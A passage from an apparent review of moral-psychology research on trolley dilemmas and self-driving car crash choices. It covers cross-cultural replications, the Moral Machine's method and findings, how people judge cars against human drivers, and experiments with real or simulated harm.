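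The researchers then excluded 80.6% of the participants from the main analysis. The most common reason was prior knowledge of this kind of dilemma, which 52.7% of participants had. Others failed a question about what happened in the story, found the material confusing, had technical problems or weren't native speakers of the survey's language. The researchers also ran the analysis with the participants who had prior knowledge included, and again with nobody excluded.

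They reported the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. They counted a factor above 10 as strong evidence for an effect, a factor below 1/10 as strong evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive. The table gives the size of the force effect in standard deviations, then the evidence that force and intention interact.

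| Cluster | Force effect, trolley | Force effect, speedboat | People left for the trolley interaction test | Bayes factor for the interaction, trolley | Same, with familiar people included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.59 | 323 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 0.37 | 690 | 9.4 | 3.1 million |
| Western | 0.29 | 0.27 | 2,971 | 150 billion | about 10³⁰ |

People in every cluster of countries judged pushing someone with a pole to be worse than opening a trapdoor, with effect sizes around the original 0.40. This is good evidence that the dislike of personal force isn't unique to Western countries.

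The interaction is clear in the West but uncertain in the East and South, where the results don't rule it out. Bago and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,800 people in each cluster, but after exclusions they had far fewer in the East and South. When they excluded nobody, the evidence from the trolley stories became strong in the East too. The speedboat results stayed inconclusive in both the East and South however the researchers analysed the data. They suspect that people there may have struggled to follow stories written for Americans. In the East, 19% of participants called the material confusing, compared with 9% in the West.

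Bago and colleagues also improved on the original study by replacing Joe's deliberate shove, a doubtful case of intended harm, with the ordinary Footbridge push, where the plan clearly depends on using the man's body. They used Switch instead of the version of Loop with the weight on the track. The drawback is that the four stories now differ in more details.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers compared Switch with the trapdoor version of Footbridge. This comparison is more relevant to cars because neither case involves personal force. People rated the trapdoor case lower than Switch, by about 1.0 point in the Eastern cluster and about 1.5 points in the other two. The researchers treat this as an effect of intention, but a trapdoor also moves the victim into the trolley's path. Loop is a closer match for a car, and its gap from Switch in the 42-country survey was small.

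### How much the level of acceptance varies

The share of people who accept each act varies a great deal, even though the order is shared. *Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas* (2012), by Ahlenius and Tännsjö, is especially useful because it used large random samples. Jiang and Harvey (2025) quote its American and Chinese figures in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*. *Ok Google*, a study of collecting survey answers through voice assistants, gives the percentages from Hauser and colleagues' web study. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* compared the usual participants on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, with inexperienced ones.

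| Sample | Accept acting in Switch | Accept acting in Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues, web volunteers | 89% | 11% |
| Mechanical Turk, usual participants | 74% | 26% |
| Mechanical Turk, inexperienced participants | 83% | 22% |
| Ahlenius and Tännsjö, United States | 81% | 39% |
| Ahlenius and Tännsjö, China | 52% | 22% |
| Awad and colleagues, 42-country average | 81% | 51% |

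Every row has the same order, but acceptance of the push ranges from 11% to 51%. Some of that variation must come from the wording, since Hauser and colleagues asked whether the act was permissible and the Moral Machine asked what the man should do. Age may matter too. Awad and colleagues cite research in which acceptance of Footbridge-type sacrifices rose over the decades, to about 45–60% among people born after 1990.

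Wording can't explain the differences between countries within one survey. Awad and colleagues looked for an explanation in relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. They reasoned that people tend to trust someone less for endorsing sacrifice. Losing a few friends over an unpopular opinion matters less if you can easily find new ones, but if your relationships are for life, you have more reason not to voice such opinions, or even form them. So endorsement should be lower where relational mobility is lower.

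Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with endorsement of the sacrifice at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The association remained after adjustment for individualism, wealth and religiosity. The researchers point out that the opposite result was possible, because people who compete for new friends might feel more pressure to seem trustworthy.

I would still be careful with it.

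The Asian countries account for most of the association, and the reported p-values imply that there were only six of them. The finding about trust comes from Western societies, where relational mobility is high, so nobody had shown that people lose friends by endorsing sacrifice where relational mobility is low, which the theory assumes. Bago and colleagues tested a related idea, that force and intention would matter more in collectivist countries, but their planned tests were inconclusive.

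Studies that compare only the United States with China or Japan can also exaggerate the contrast between East and West. In the 42-country data, the United States is among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice one person to save others, while China and Japan are among the Eastern countries least willing to do so.

Jiang and Harvey ran a smaller comparison of 94 English and 94 Chinese participants. Both groups were more favourable to acting in Switch than in Footbridge. The Chinese participants were less favourable than the English to acting in Switch (d = 0.31), but the groups did not differ clearly on Footbridge. One sentence in the paper's results reverses the Switch difference, but the direction given here matches the abstract and discussion. Replacing death with an injury that left no lasting harm made no detectable difference in either group, much as Gold and colleagues found.

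An engineer could test that a planner doesn't score the variant above the plain swerve, and that order fits the averages in all 42 countries. A rule based on the level of approval, such as swerving if at least 70% of the public would approve, can give different results in different countries. On Ahlenius and Tännsjö's figures for Switch, the car would swerve in the United States and stay in its lane in China.

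### Who answered

About 20,000 Moral Machine visitors filled in an optional survey about themselves. Of these, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. They also leaned left and were not very religious. Unlike most people, they had chosen to visit a website about moral dilemmas.

Sampling only people who visited the website distorts the percentages themselves most. The 51% for Footbridge describes the site's visitors, and the 39% from the random American sample is probably a better guide to what the American public thinks. Comparisons between countries are also less reliable, because a young graduate with a good internet connection may be fairly typical in one country and unusual in another. Some of the apparent difference between two countries could come from who found the website, and the correlations with relational mobility have the same problem.

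The order of the cases is more reliable. Self-selection could have produced it only if the website attracted people who rank the cases differently from everyone else, not just people who are more willing to sacrifice someone. Switch also ranked above Loop in the random samples in the United States, China and Russia. About 65% of the people who finished the survey by Bago and colleagues were women, whereas most Moral Machine participants were men, yet Switch ranked above the trapdoor case in every cluster.

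Self-selection can make countries seem to agree more than they do. If the same sort of person visits the site in every country, the 42 samples will resemble one another more than the 42 populations do. Both projects also relied mainly on young, educated people with internet access.

### Places the websites don't reach

Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, presented the cases in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua, most of whom grow their own food. Alongside the trolley cases, they used a story about a cattle stampede in which a man can either close a gate, which sends the herd towards one person, or push someone into a gap in the fence.

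In the first study, 94% said they would throw the switch and 78% said they would push the man off the bridge, but the sample was small and the difference could be due to chance (p = .15). The gap was clearer in the stampede case, with 94% for the gate and 62% for the push. The second study asked 120 adults to rate the acts from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). The trolley ratings were almost the same, at 3.70 for the switch and 3.64 for the push. The stampede gap was larger but not statistically significant. The second study had a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so its results are evidence against a large gap in this village but not against a small one.

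The villagers showed no omission bias either. They rated calling a man into the path of a truck, to save five others, about the same as failing to warn him as he walked into it. An earlier study of a Maya community in Mexico also found no omission bias, though people there did object more to harm that involved physical contact or was used as a means to an end. If other communities show the same pattern, the preference for letting harm happen over causing it may be less widely shared than the ranking of the three trolley cases.

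Some answers changed over time even within the village. Among the 47 people who took part in both rounds of the first study, refusals to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. The researchers speculated that the unrelated interviews beforehand may have contributed.

The Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, by contrast, rarely chose to sacrifice the one man. Winking and Koster report that the researchers who studied the Yali attributed this largely to fear that the dead man's relatives would take revenge. Someone who refuses for that reason is weighing consequences, including some the story leaves out. An engineer who saw only the percentages could easily mistake the refusals for a rule against killing one person to save five.

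## Judgements about cars that swerve or stay in lane

Omission bias leads people to judge a bystander leniently for leaving the switch alone. A self-driving car can't do nothing in the same sense, because its planner scores staying in lane as one path among others. But survey respondents may still see staying in lane as allowing harm, and swerving as harming whoever is in the new path. Since 2015, several teams have collected judgements that show how much this distinction matters to people when the agent is a car.

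### A car people praise but wouldn't buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. They illustrated three kinds of unavoidable crash. In the first, the car must either hit several pedestrians or swerve into one passer-by. In the second, it can spare one pedestrian only by killing its own passenger. The third is the same as the second, but with several pedestrians.

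Most of the surveys' questions were about the passenger. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents also placed the most moral way to program such a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and their median answer was 85.

In the second survey, the number of pedestrians ranged from 1 to 100. When sacrificing the passenger would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved, and approval rose with the number saved. The low figure could reflect omission bias, since people declined to make a swerve that swapped one life for another. It could also reflect a belief that a car should give its passenger special protection. The survey can't separate these motives because both lead to the same answer.

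The fourth survey comes closer to doing so. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among different types of algorithm, one of which always swerved when the car was about to run over people on the road. They did this three times, to rate how moral each algorithm was, how comfortable they were with other cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. The algorithm that always swerved did well on all three ratings when it hit one pedestrian to save ten people, but badly when it hit one to save one other. So people don't seem to mind a car swerving into a bystander if it saves enough lives. The low ratings when the numbers were equal may reflect a mild preference for staying in lane, but someone with no such preference could also think it pointless to swerve in that case.

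When the same algorithm killed its own passenger to save ten people, participants gave it a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for buying it themselves. A similar gap appeared when 259 people imagined themselves in the car with another person, such as a family member. On average they still rated the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and a family member was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

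Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people want everyone else to ride in cars that minimise deaths, but want their own car to protect its passengers. Participants also disliked the obvious remedy of requiring the same programming in every car. Their median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a car that the government required to minimise casualties. If buyers behaved this way, the rule could cause more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars than the required programming would prevent.

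Those purchase figures deserve some caution, because in 2015 people were guessing about a product they couldn't buy, and the researchers warned that the attitudes might not last. Even so, the majority answer to "What should the car do?" differs from the majority answer to "Which car would you get into?", so anyone writing a test case has to specify the question as well as the crash.

### How the Moral Machine measures a preference

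The trolley answers from 42 countries came from an extra feature of the Moral Machine website. In the site's main mode, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. Staying on course kills one group and swerving kills another, and the visitor picks an outcome in answer to "What should the self-driving car do?" *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

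Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a girl, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 cover six contrasts, twice each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against large, and high status against low. For the contrast in numbers, the site puts the same characters on both sides and then adds one to four more to one side.

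Three other things also vary at random in every dilemma: which group the car will hit if it does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A visitor might have to choose between continuing straight ahead, which would kill three elderly people crossing on a red signal, and swerving into a barrier, which would kill three passengers, one of them a boy. One answer reveals very little, because the groups differ in age, legality and relation to the car all at once.

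With millions of answers the features can be pulled apart. The method is conjoint analysis, which estimates the influence of several features from choices between bundles of them. As Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement, it works like this:

1. Split each dilemma into two records, one for each group. Mark a group 1 if the visitor spared it and 0 if not.
2. Average the marks of all the groups that share a feature, such as being young.
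3. Subtract the average for the groups with the opposite feature.

ΔP = P(spared, given the feature) − P(spared, given the opposite feature)

This difference is the average marginal component effect. The site assigns the other features at random, so they should be equally common on both sides of the subtraction and cancel out. Where the site showed some combinations more often than others, the researchers reweighted the data. The calculation assumes that a visitor's answer doesn't depend on earlier dilemmas or on which outcome appears on the left. The researchers checked both assumptions and found only small differences.

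### Staying on course against saving more lives

ΔP for staying on course over swerving was 0.06. Because one group dies in every dilemma, this means visitors chose to stay about 53% of the time and to swerve about 47%. ΔP for sparing the young over the old was 0.49, or roughly 75% to 25%.

Awad and colleagues identify saving more lives as one of the three strongest preferences, together with sparing humans over pets and sparing the young. They show its strength as a bar in a chart without printing the number, but they also plot it by country on a scale marked from 0.4 to 0.6. A reasonable estimate is therefore about 0.5, which is about eight times the strength of the preference for staying on course.

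If the two preferences simply add up, visitors would save the larger group about 78% of the time when the car could do so by staying on course, and about 72% of the time when it had to swerve. By this rough calculation, having to swerve lowers the rate by only about six percentage points. If the same figures held for the plain road case, a large majority would still want the car to steer onto the shoulder.

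In the published paper, Awad and colleagues describe the three strong preferences they found as building blocks for a discussion of machine ethics. In the accepted manuscript, they also wrote that the preference for the car not to change direction seemed too weak to be fully relevant to policy. They dropped that remark from the published version, and there is good reason to be wary of it.

The 0.06 is an average over all the dilemmas the site showed. Many of them pitted people against pets, or children against the elderly, and a visitor who is determined to save the child will do so whichever way the car has to go, regardless of any preference about swerving. If other features settled two-thirds of the answers, the remaining third would have to split 59 to 41 to produce the same overall 0.06. The site later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides. The researchers left these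 out of the main results, but they expected that including them would increase the effect of staying on course. The figure is therefore good evidence that people care much less about swerving than about the number of deaths, but weaker evidence about what they want when the deaths are equal.

The result fits the earlier suggestion that omission bias should be weaker for a moving car than for a bystander at a switch, but doesn't confirm it, because no participant saw the same dilemma with a bystander in place of the car.

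The site doesn't include the variant of the road case in which a victim's body stops the car from reaching somebody else. In the site's crashes, passengers die when the car hits a concrete barrier and pedestrians die because they are in its way, so every death is a side effect. Bonnefon and his colleagues also left out this variant. The best available estimate of how people would judge it is therefore still the nine-point gap between two trolley cases, Switch and Loop.

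The visitors were as self-selected as the people who answered the site's trolley cases. To test how much this mattered, the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the census on age, sex, income and education. Most of the estimates hardly changed, except for the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. But reweighting can't correct for whatever else makes a person visit such a site. The strength of the preferences also differs between countries. For example, people in individualistic cultures have a stronger preference for saving the larger group. Researchers have since fitted decision models to these answers and put the same dilemmas to language models, so any bias in the sample can affect much later work.

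### An option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine must choose between two outcomes. Someone who thinks a car should ignore people's sex can't say so, and can only try to answer as if it made no difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this restriction produced the apparent wish for cars to discriminate.

Researchers asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples designed to resemble the two populations, how cars should be programmed. Each question concerned one feature of the people at risk, such as their sex. Half of the participants had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of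 those with two options chose to save women, while 97.9% of those with three chose equal treatment.

Awad and colleagues objected to the wording in a reply published alongside. The first two options contained the word "kill" and the third didn't, which they argued made the third sound kinder than it was. A car that treats children and elderly people equally could also be described as one that kills them indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the objection and run a second survey, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In that survey, 92.6% of respondents still chose equal treatment for sex and 84.7% for status. But its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, so the wording did matter. A small majority (53.1%) now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

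The reply also reported data that the first paper had left out. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could adjust a slider for each preference, with the midpoint meaning that the feature should have no influence. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices. The reply reported the answers of the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw them. These answers confirmed strong preferences for saving more lives and for saving the young. The visitors' choices in the dilemmas had also favoured people of high status, but the most common slider position for social status was the midpoint.

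Most of the argument was about age, sex and status. The rival methods give fairly similar results on the two preferences that matter most for swerving.

| How people answered | More lives or fewer | Stay on course or swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two crashes | One of the three strongest preferences | 53 to 47 for staying |
| Question about programming, with an "equal" option | Most often, save more | Most often, treat equally |
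| Slider with a neutral midpoint | Clearly towards saving more | Most often, the midpoint |

When people have the option of saying that it shouldn't matter whether the car kills by staying in lane or by swerving, that is their most common answer. Similarly, people who judged options side by side in the trolley cases tended to give up distinctions that had affected their separate judgements. Asking how to program every car may have the same effect, because people then have to choose a rule rather than react to one crash.

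However, a planner can't choose a path from "treat equally" alone. A car can ignore people's sex, but it still has to take one path or the other. If it gives no weight to staying on course, the choice depends on the number of people when five are in the lane and one is on the shoulder. When there is one person in each place, the planner needs another rule.

In a third survey by Bigman and Gray, about 90% of 993 Americans preferred a car that used only structural features, such as saving more people and killing by inaction, to one that also considered age, sex and status. Both options included killing by inaction, so the result isn't evidence that people support it.

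### Drivers and cars in the same crash

None of this shows that people judge cars differently from human drivers. To test that, researchers have to describe the same event twice and change only the agent. In Bonnefon and colleagues' fifth survey, to save pedestrians, either a driver could sacrifice himself or an algorithm could sacrifice the person in the car. The 376 participants rated the sacrifice as about equally moral in both cases, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of drivers, but average support was below the midpoint in every version.

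The comparison isn't quite even, because a driver who steers into a wall gives up his own life, but when an algorithm does the steering, the life lost is someone else's. People might consider the driver's act heroic without wanting the law to require it. This would explain why they judged the two acts alike but the two laws differently.

Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, avoided that problem in most of their scenarios by putting only pedestrians at risk. In their first study, 184 people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a car that couldn't stop in time. Each participant saw either a human driver or a self-driving car throughout. They watched the car veer towards one of two groups, then watched the scene again with the car veering towards the other, and chose the more acceptable action. One scenario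 set one adult on the pavement against two on the road, another set children against twice as many adults, and a third set the car's two occupants against two pedestrians. A second study used simpler animations and varied the details more finely.

Across both studies, people judged human drivers and self-driving cars largely alike, except that they more strongly preferred the self-driving car to do whatever minimised harm.

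Participants' viewpoint also affected their judgements. Some watched from inside the car, some as uninvolved observers and some as one of the pedestrians in danger. Those in the pedestrian's place preferred the car to endanger its occupants rather than them, but they did not favour themselves over other pedestrians. This self-interest was more common in judgements about human drivers than about self-driving cars. Bonnefon and his colleagues had found that people also favoured themselves as passengers, so a survey that puts its readers in only one position will pick up that position's bias.

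In *Humans, machines, and double standards* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023), participants rated what the driver or the car had already done, from 1 ("very reprehensible") to 6 ("very justifiable"), rather than choosing what should happen. In the first experiment, 187 people judged a human driver and 173 judged an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle was on a single-lane road and could either hit an obstacle and kill the person inside or hit one, two or five pedestrians. Each participant rated every combination of victim and number of pedestrians four times, giving 24 ratings.

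The more lives an action saved, the better people rated it, whoever was in control. But they always rated the human driver's action as more justifiable than the same action by the car, whether the occupant or the pedestrians died. In a second experiment, the researchers named the vehicle Alina and described it as if it had a mind, which reduced the difference in ratings but did not eliminate it.

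Mayer and her colleagues also tested whether people would be especially keen for a machine to save the greater number, or would give a driver extra credit for sacrificing himself. The first experiment slightly supported both ideas, but the second did not. Overall, people judged machines more harshly than human drivers by a fairly uniform amount.

A uniform penalty lowers the car's ratings without changing their order. In a hypothetical example, a driver scores 5 for saving five pedestrians and 3 for killing them, while a car scores half a point lower for each action, at 4.5 and 2.5. People still rate saving the pedestrians higher, so a test case that checks only the order of the ratings gives the same result for both agents. A rule that accepts any action rated at least 5 would accept saving the pedestrians when the driver does it but not when the car does.

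Neither of the last two studies could reveal omission bias, because staying on course wasn't an option in either. The car in the virtual-reality study had to veer left or right, and the vehicle on the single-lane road had to hit one of two things. The clearest evidence on acting and failing to act comes from a study without cars, *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), by Bertram Malle and colleagues. In their trolley-type dilemma, either a person or a robot could sacrifice one person to save four.

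Mayer and colleagues report that people found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the human. People blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but this leniency towards inaction didn't fully extend to robots, which got more blame than humans for doing nothing. Malle and others later found that the difference in blame between robots and humans shrank when the robot looked more human, much as the gap narrowed for the car called Alina.

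These studies suggest that people prefer outcomes with fewer deaths whether a human or a machine is acting, but don't blame the two by the same standard. Mayer and her colleagues found that participants judged cars more harshly than people whatever the cars did, and earlier work they cite also found that people blame autonomous vehicles more than drivers. It is less clear whether people hold machines to a stricter duty to minimise harm. Malle's research on robots and the virtual-reality study suggest they do, but the larger set of ratings collected by Mayer and her colleagues shows no reliable sign of it. The results may differ because participants were asked what an agent *should* do in one case and how justifiable its action was in the other.

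Omission bias is the part of human moral judgement least likely to carry over to autonomous vehicles. If an engineer penalised every swerve because trolley surveys show that people judge bystanders more leniently for doing nothing, she would be relying on a leniency that people may not extend to a car that stays in its lane.

### When nobody knows who will be hit

The crashes described so far all have certain outcomes. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that this was technologically unrealistic, since their imaginary car identifies everyone correctly and predicts exactly who will die. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) removed that certainty in two experiments with 1,638 participants in total. They separated risk, where people know the probability of each outcome, from uncertainty, where people don't know the probabilities.

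Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve* describes a choice in which a car can either brake in its lane or swerve, and either action might hit another road user. When participants knew the probabilities of a collision, their preferences shifted considerably with them, but their answers varied less when the probabilities were unknown. Overall, they treated an emergency stop in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it didn't minimise the expected loss.

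If braking in lane has a 60% chance of killing the pedestrian ahead and swerving has a 50% chance of killing someone on the pavement, a planner that minimises expected deaths will swerve. Someone who regards braking in lane as the default may well want it to brake, though they would presumably want it to swerve if swerving had only a 5% chance of killing someone. The practical question is at what probability between 5% and 50% their preference changes.

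In the second experiment, participants judged what the car had done after learning that it had hit somebody. Knowing the outcome affected their view of staying in lane less than their view of swerving. People who read news reports of crashes also judge them in hindsight, so they will probably be more forgiving of a car that brakes in its lane and kills someone than of one that swerves and kills someone, even if both choices were reasonable at the time.

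The apparent conflict with the Moral Machine, where staying on course was barely more popular than swerving, may arise because "staying" means something different in the two studies. The Moral Machine's car has no brakes, so staying on course does nothing to help anybody. The car in the experiments by Meder and colleagues makes an emergency stop, which is itself an action and lowers the speed of any collision. Other road users are also likely to expect a car to brake in lane. People could favour braking in lane for those reasons without having any bias towards inaction.

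The other difference is whether the outcomes are certain. If staying in the lane will definitely kill five people and swerving onto the shoulder will definitely kill one, most people decide by comparing the numbers. If the odds are unknown, they can't make that comparison, and a sensible habit has more influence. Both explanations could be true. Telling them apart would require a study that varies the brakes and the odds separately in the same crash.

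A test case has to state the odds of death and whether the car can brake, because both may affect how people judge staying in lane. People may give staying in lane little special support when the brakes have failed and every death is certain, but considerable support when the car can brake and the odds are unknown. Real planners nearly always face the second situation.

### Crossing the line to pass a cyclist

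More recent work has moved further from trolley problems, to driving situations in which nobody need be hurt. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, twelve from universities and six from industry. The specialists watched a video of an automated car stuck behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger had an important meeting to get to. Solid double yellow lines prohibited overtaking and no safe passing zone was in sight, but the opposite lane was empty.

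Here too the car can stay in its lane or leave it. If it stays, the passenger will be late. If it leaves, it breaks a traffic rule and takes on some extra risk. The specialists consistently put safety first. How strictly they applied the rule depended on the context, and they also considered efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. From the interviews, the researchers drew up thirteen categories of reasons that a car's manoeuvres should take into account. They proposed a framework in which the car may depart from the letter of the law if following it would undermine more important values and the departure is justified.

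Suryana and colleagues interviewed eighteen specialists, recruited through professional contacts and referrals, who don't represent the public. The study collected their reasons and didn't count how many favoured each option, so it is best used for finding out what a test case ought to mention. The trolley-style surveys specify how many people each path will kill. The specialists' reasons suggest adding how far ahead the car can see, what the road markings permit and how much room the cyclist has.

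## What people do in virtual reality and when the harm is real

Someone who answers in a survey that a car should swerve doesn't have to watch it happen. If people act differently when somebody is about to get hurt, test cases based on survey answers may contradict those based on behaviour, and an engineer would have to choose between them. Researchers can't stage a real trolley dilemma, so they have used simulated deaths and milder harms that participants believed were real.

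### Five mice or one

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) brought 192 students one at a time into a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock after 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The students didn't know that the machine would not deliver a shock. Another 83 students only read about the scene and said whether they would press the button.

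In the real group, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of the hypothetical group said they would. People were therefore about half as likely to let the five mice suffer when the mice were in the room (16% against 34%, p = .017).

The researchers also tested whether they could predict who would press. A week or two before the session, the students had rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone in ten written dilemmas, most of them closer to Footbridge than to Switch. These ratings didn't significantly predict the real choice (odds ratio 1.35, p = .406, where a ratio of 1 would mean no connection). In the hypothetical group, the ratings did predict the answer about the mice (odds ratio 2.14, p = .030). Among students who faced the real choice, those more favourable to sacrifice felt less doubt and discomfort about it.

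Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt pointed out in a commentary that a significant result and a nonsignificant result don't show that the two differ. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and said the experiment was far too small for that test. They still thought it gave good evidence that the questionnaire didn't predict behaviour. But the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the real group's odds ratio of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 from the hypothetical group. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the questionnaire predicts real choices as well as imagined ones.

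It is also unclear whether the students believed the set-up. In the debriefing, they said they had been 55% certain on average that no shock would come, but they also learned there that the mice were unharmed, so hindsight may have raised the figure. Only 12 claimed to have been completely certain, and leaving them out didn't change the results.

A test case based only on what most people favour would have the same result for either group, because a clear majority of both diverted the shock.

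### Meals, money and shocks to people

With a different kind of harm, the gap was in the opposite direction, and fewer people acted than predicted they would. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford describe their experiment in which five children in a Ugandan orphanage were about to lose a meal. Participants could click a switch so that one other child lost a meal instead. Among British participants, 91% predicted that they would click, and 80% of those facing the real decision did. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73% and 49%. The choice of evidence does matter here, since a clear majority of Chinese participants predicted that they would click, but only about half did so in practice.

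Bostyn and Roets suggest that taking away a benefit differs from inflicting pain. The meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children got extra food whatever participants clicked, and the loss would happen weeks later on another continent. That may well be the reason, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

A follow-up with the same meals is more relevant to test cases because it checked whether the order of two cases in people's judgements also holds in their actions. Participants could save the five either by clicking a switch or, as in Footbridge, by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. Fewer participants judged dragging permissible than clicking, but the number who actually did each did not differ significantly. Colman and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove there was no difference, and dragging a photo is very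 different from shoving a man. Still, a planner could fail a test based on the order of people's judgements but pass one based on their actions.

Later experiments used real shocks on people. Bostyn's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* describes the procedure. Three volunteers sat with electrodes on their wrists, and two of them were about to receive a safe but painful shock. The participant could let that happen, or walk up to the third volunteer, look them in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder to shock that person instead.

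*Beyond Hypotheticals*, an early report on 438 participants, found no effect of physical closeness on what people did. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, the later version with 794 participants in two studies, again found no significant effect. Yet in the experiments on stated choices that PsyPost covered, distance from the victim did affect what people chose. There are now two kinds of real harm where a feature that affects people's judgements made no detectable difference to their actions.

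The shock experiments did find a link between the written dilemmas and behaviour, which the later report describes as moderate and Bostyn himself as "very modest". Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, also found a link, over a much longer gap. He recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley questions four to five years earlier and gave them dilemmas in which other participants' one-dollar bonuses were at stake instead of lives. The old answers significantly predicted the new choices. Together with the mouse experiment, these results suggest that written answers give some indication of who will act, but not enough to predict what any one person will do.

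Dickinson's participants also showed little sign of omission bias. He split them into two halves by personality, and at most 7% of each half ever left the lever alone when pulling it would have saved more bonuses. But the stakes were tiny, and working through 15 versions in a row probably encourages people to settle on a rule.

After watching the shocks, Bostyn's participants faced the same choice again, and about a third changed their decision, mostly to share the pain fairly. He writes that the first decision did not predict the second. This can be true even though two-thirds of people repeated their choice. For example, if 80% of people choose one option in each round and the two rounds are unrelated, 32% will switch. Other participants gave reasons that trolley stories leave out, such as that the pair at least had each other, and one felt that fate had decided who sat where.

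### Trolleys in a headset

Virtual reality lets researchers show a death without killing anyone. In the best-known study, by Carlos David Navarrete and colleagues in 2012, participants could reroute a train with a joystick. Nicholson reports in *Killing 1 Person to Save 5* that 90% rerouted it, killing one hiker to save five.

The study also had a version in which the participant saved the five by leaving the controls alone. According to Pucci and Gagliardi's (2025) review of 29 papers, *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, 90% of participants saved the five when they had to act to do so, and 88% did when they had to leave the controls alone. A strong omission bias would have made the first figure lower. However, participants were more emotionally aroused when they had to act, and those who were more aroused were less likely to sacrifice the one.

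Several other experiments in the review compared virtual reality with a written version of the same dilemma.

| Case | Participants | Sacrificed the one in virtual reality | Favoured it in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| Switch | 60 | 82% | 77% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 70% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 62 | 63% | 10% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 54% | 41% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 43% | 31% |

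In every row, more people sacrificed the one person in the simulation than favoured doing so on paper. The gap in Footbridge ranges from 12 to 53 points, and the samples are small. Some of the experiments also changed the question, because they recorded what people did in the headset but asked for a moral judgement on paper. Nobody actually dies in the simulation, so someone who pushes a computer character off a bridge may be curious, or may be playing the game as they think the researchers intended.

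In virtual reality, people still seem more willing to throw the switch than to push the man in the trolley cases. In one small study with headsets at home, everyone threw the switch and 60% pushed. There is less support for the finding that people are more reluctant to cause harm through personal force. In another study, 53% of participants sacrificed the man when they had to push him and 55% when they had to make a gesture.

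Comparing Switch with Loop would be more useful for a planner. None of the experiments Pucci and Gagliardi list used Loop, and neither did those with mice, meals or shocks. For the variant of the road case, an engineer still has only stated judgements to rely on.

### Driving with no time to think

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, had participants drive a virtual car on a suburban road. The two lanes ahead were each blocked by a randomly chosen object, animal or person, and the driver had to choose which one to hit. Participants made some of these choices under severe time pressure.

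The researchers then fitted three models to the choices. The first estimated a separate number for every pair of obstacles, so it could capture any pattern. The second gave each obstacle a single number, its "value of life", and predicted each choice from the two obstacles' numbers, much as a reward model predicts a preference from two scores. The third used one number for each category of obstacle. If the second model predicts choices as well as the first, people are in effect ranking all the obstacles on one scale.

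The researchers concluded that simple scales of this kind describe the choices well. They also found that people chose less consistently under severe time pressure, and they took this as a reason to let algorithms decide.

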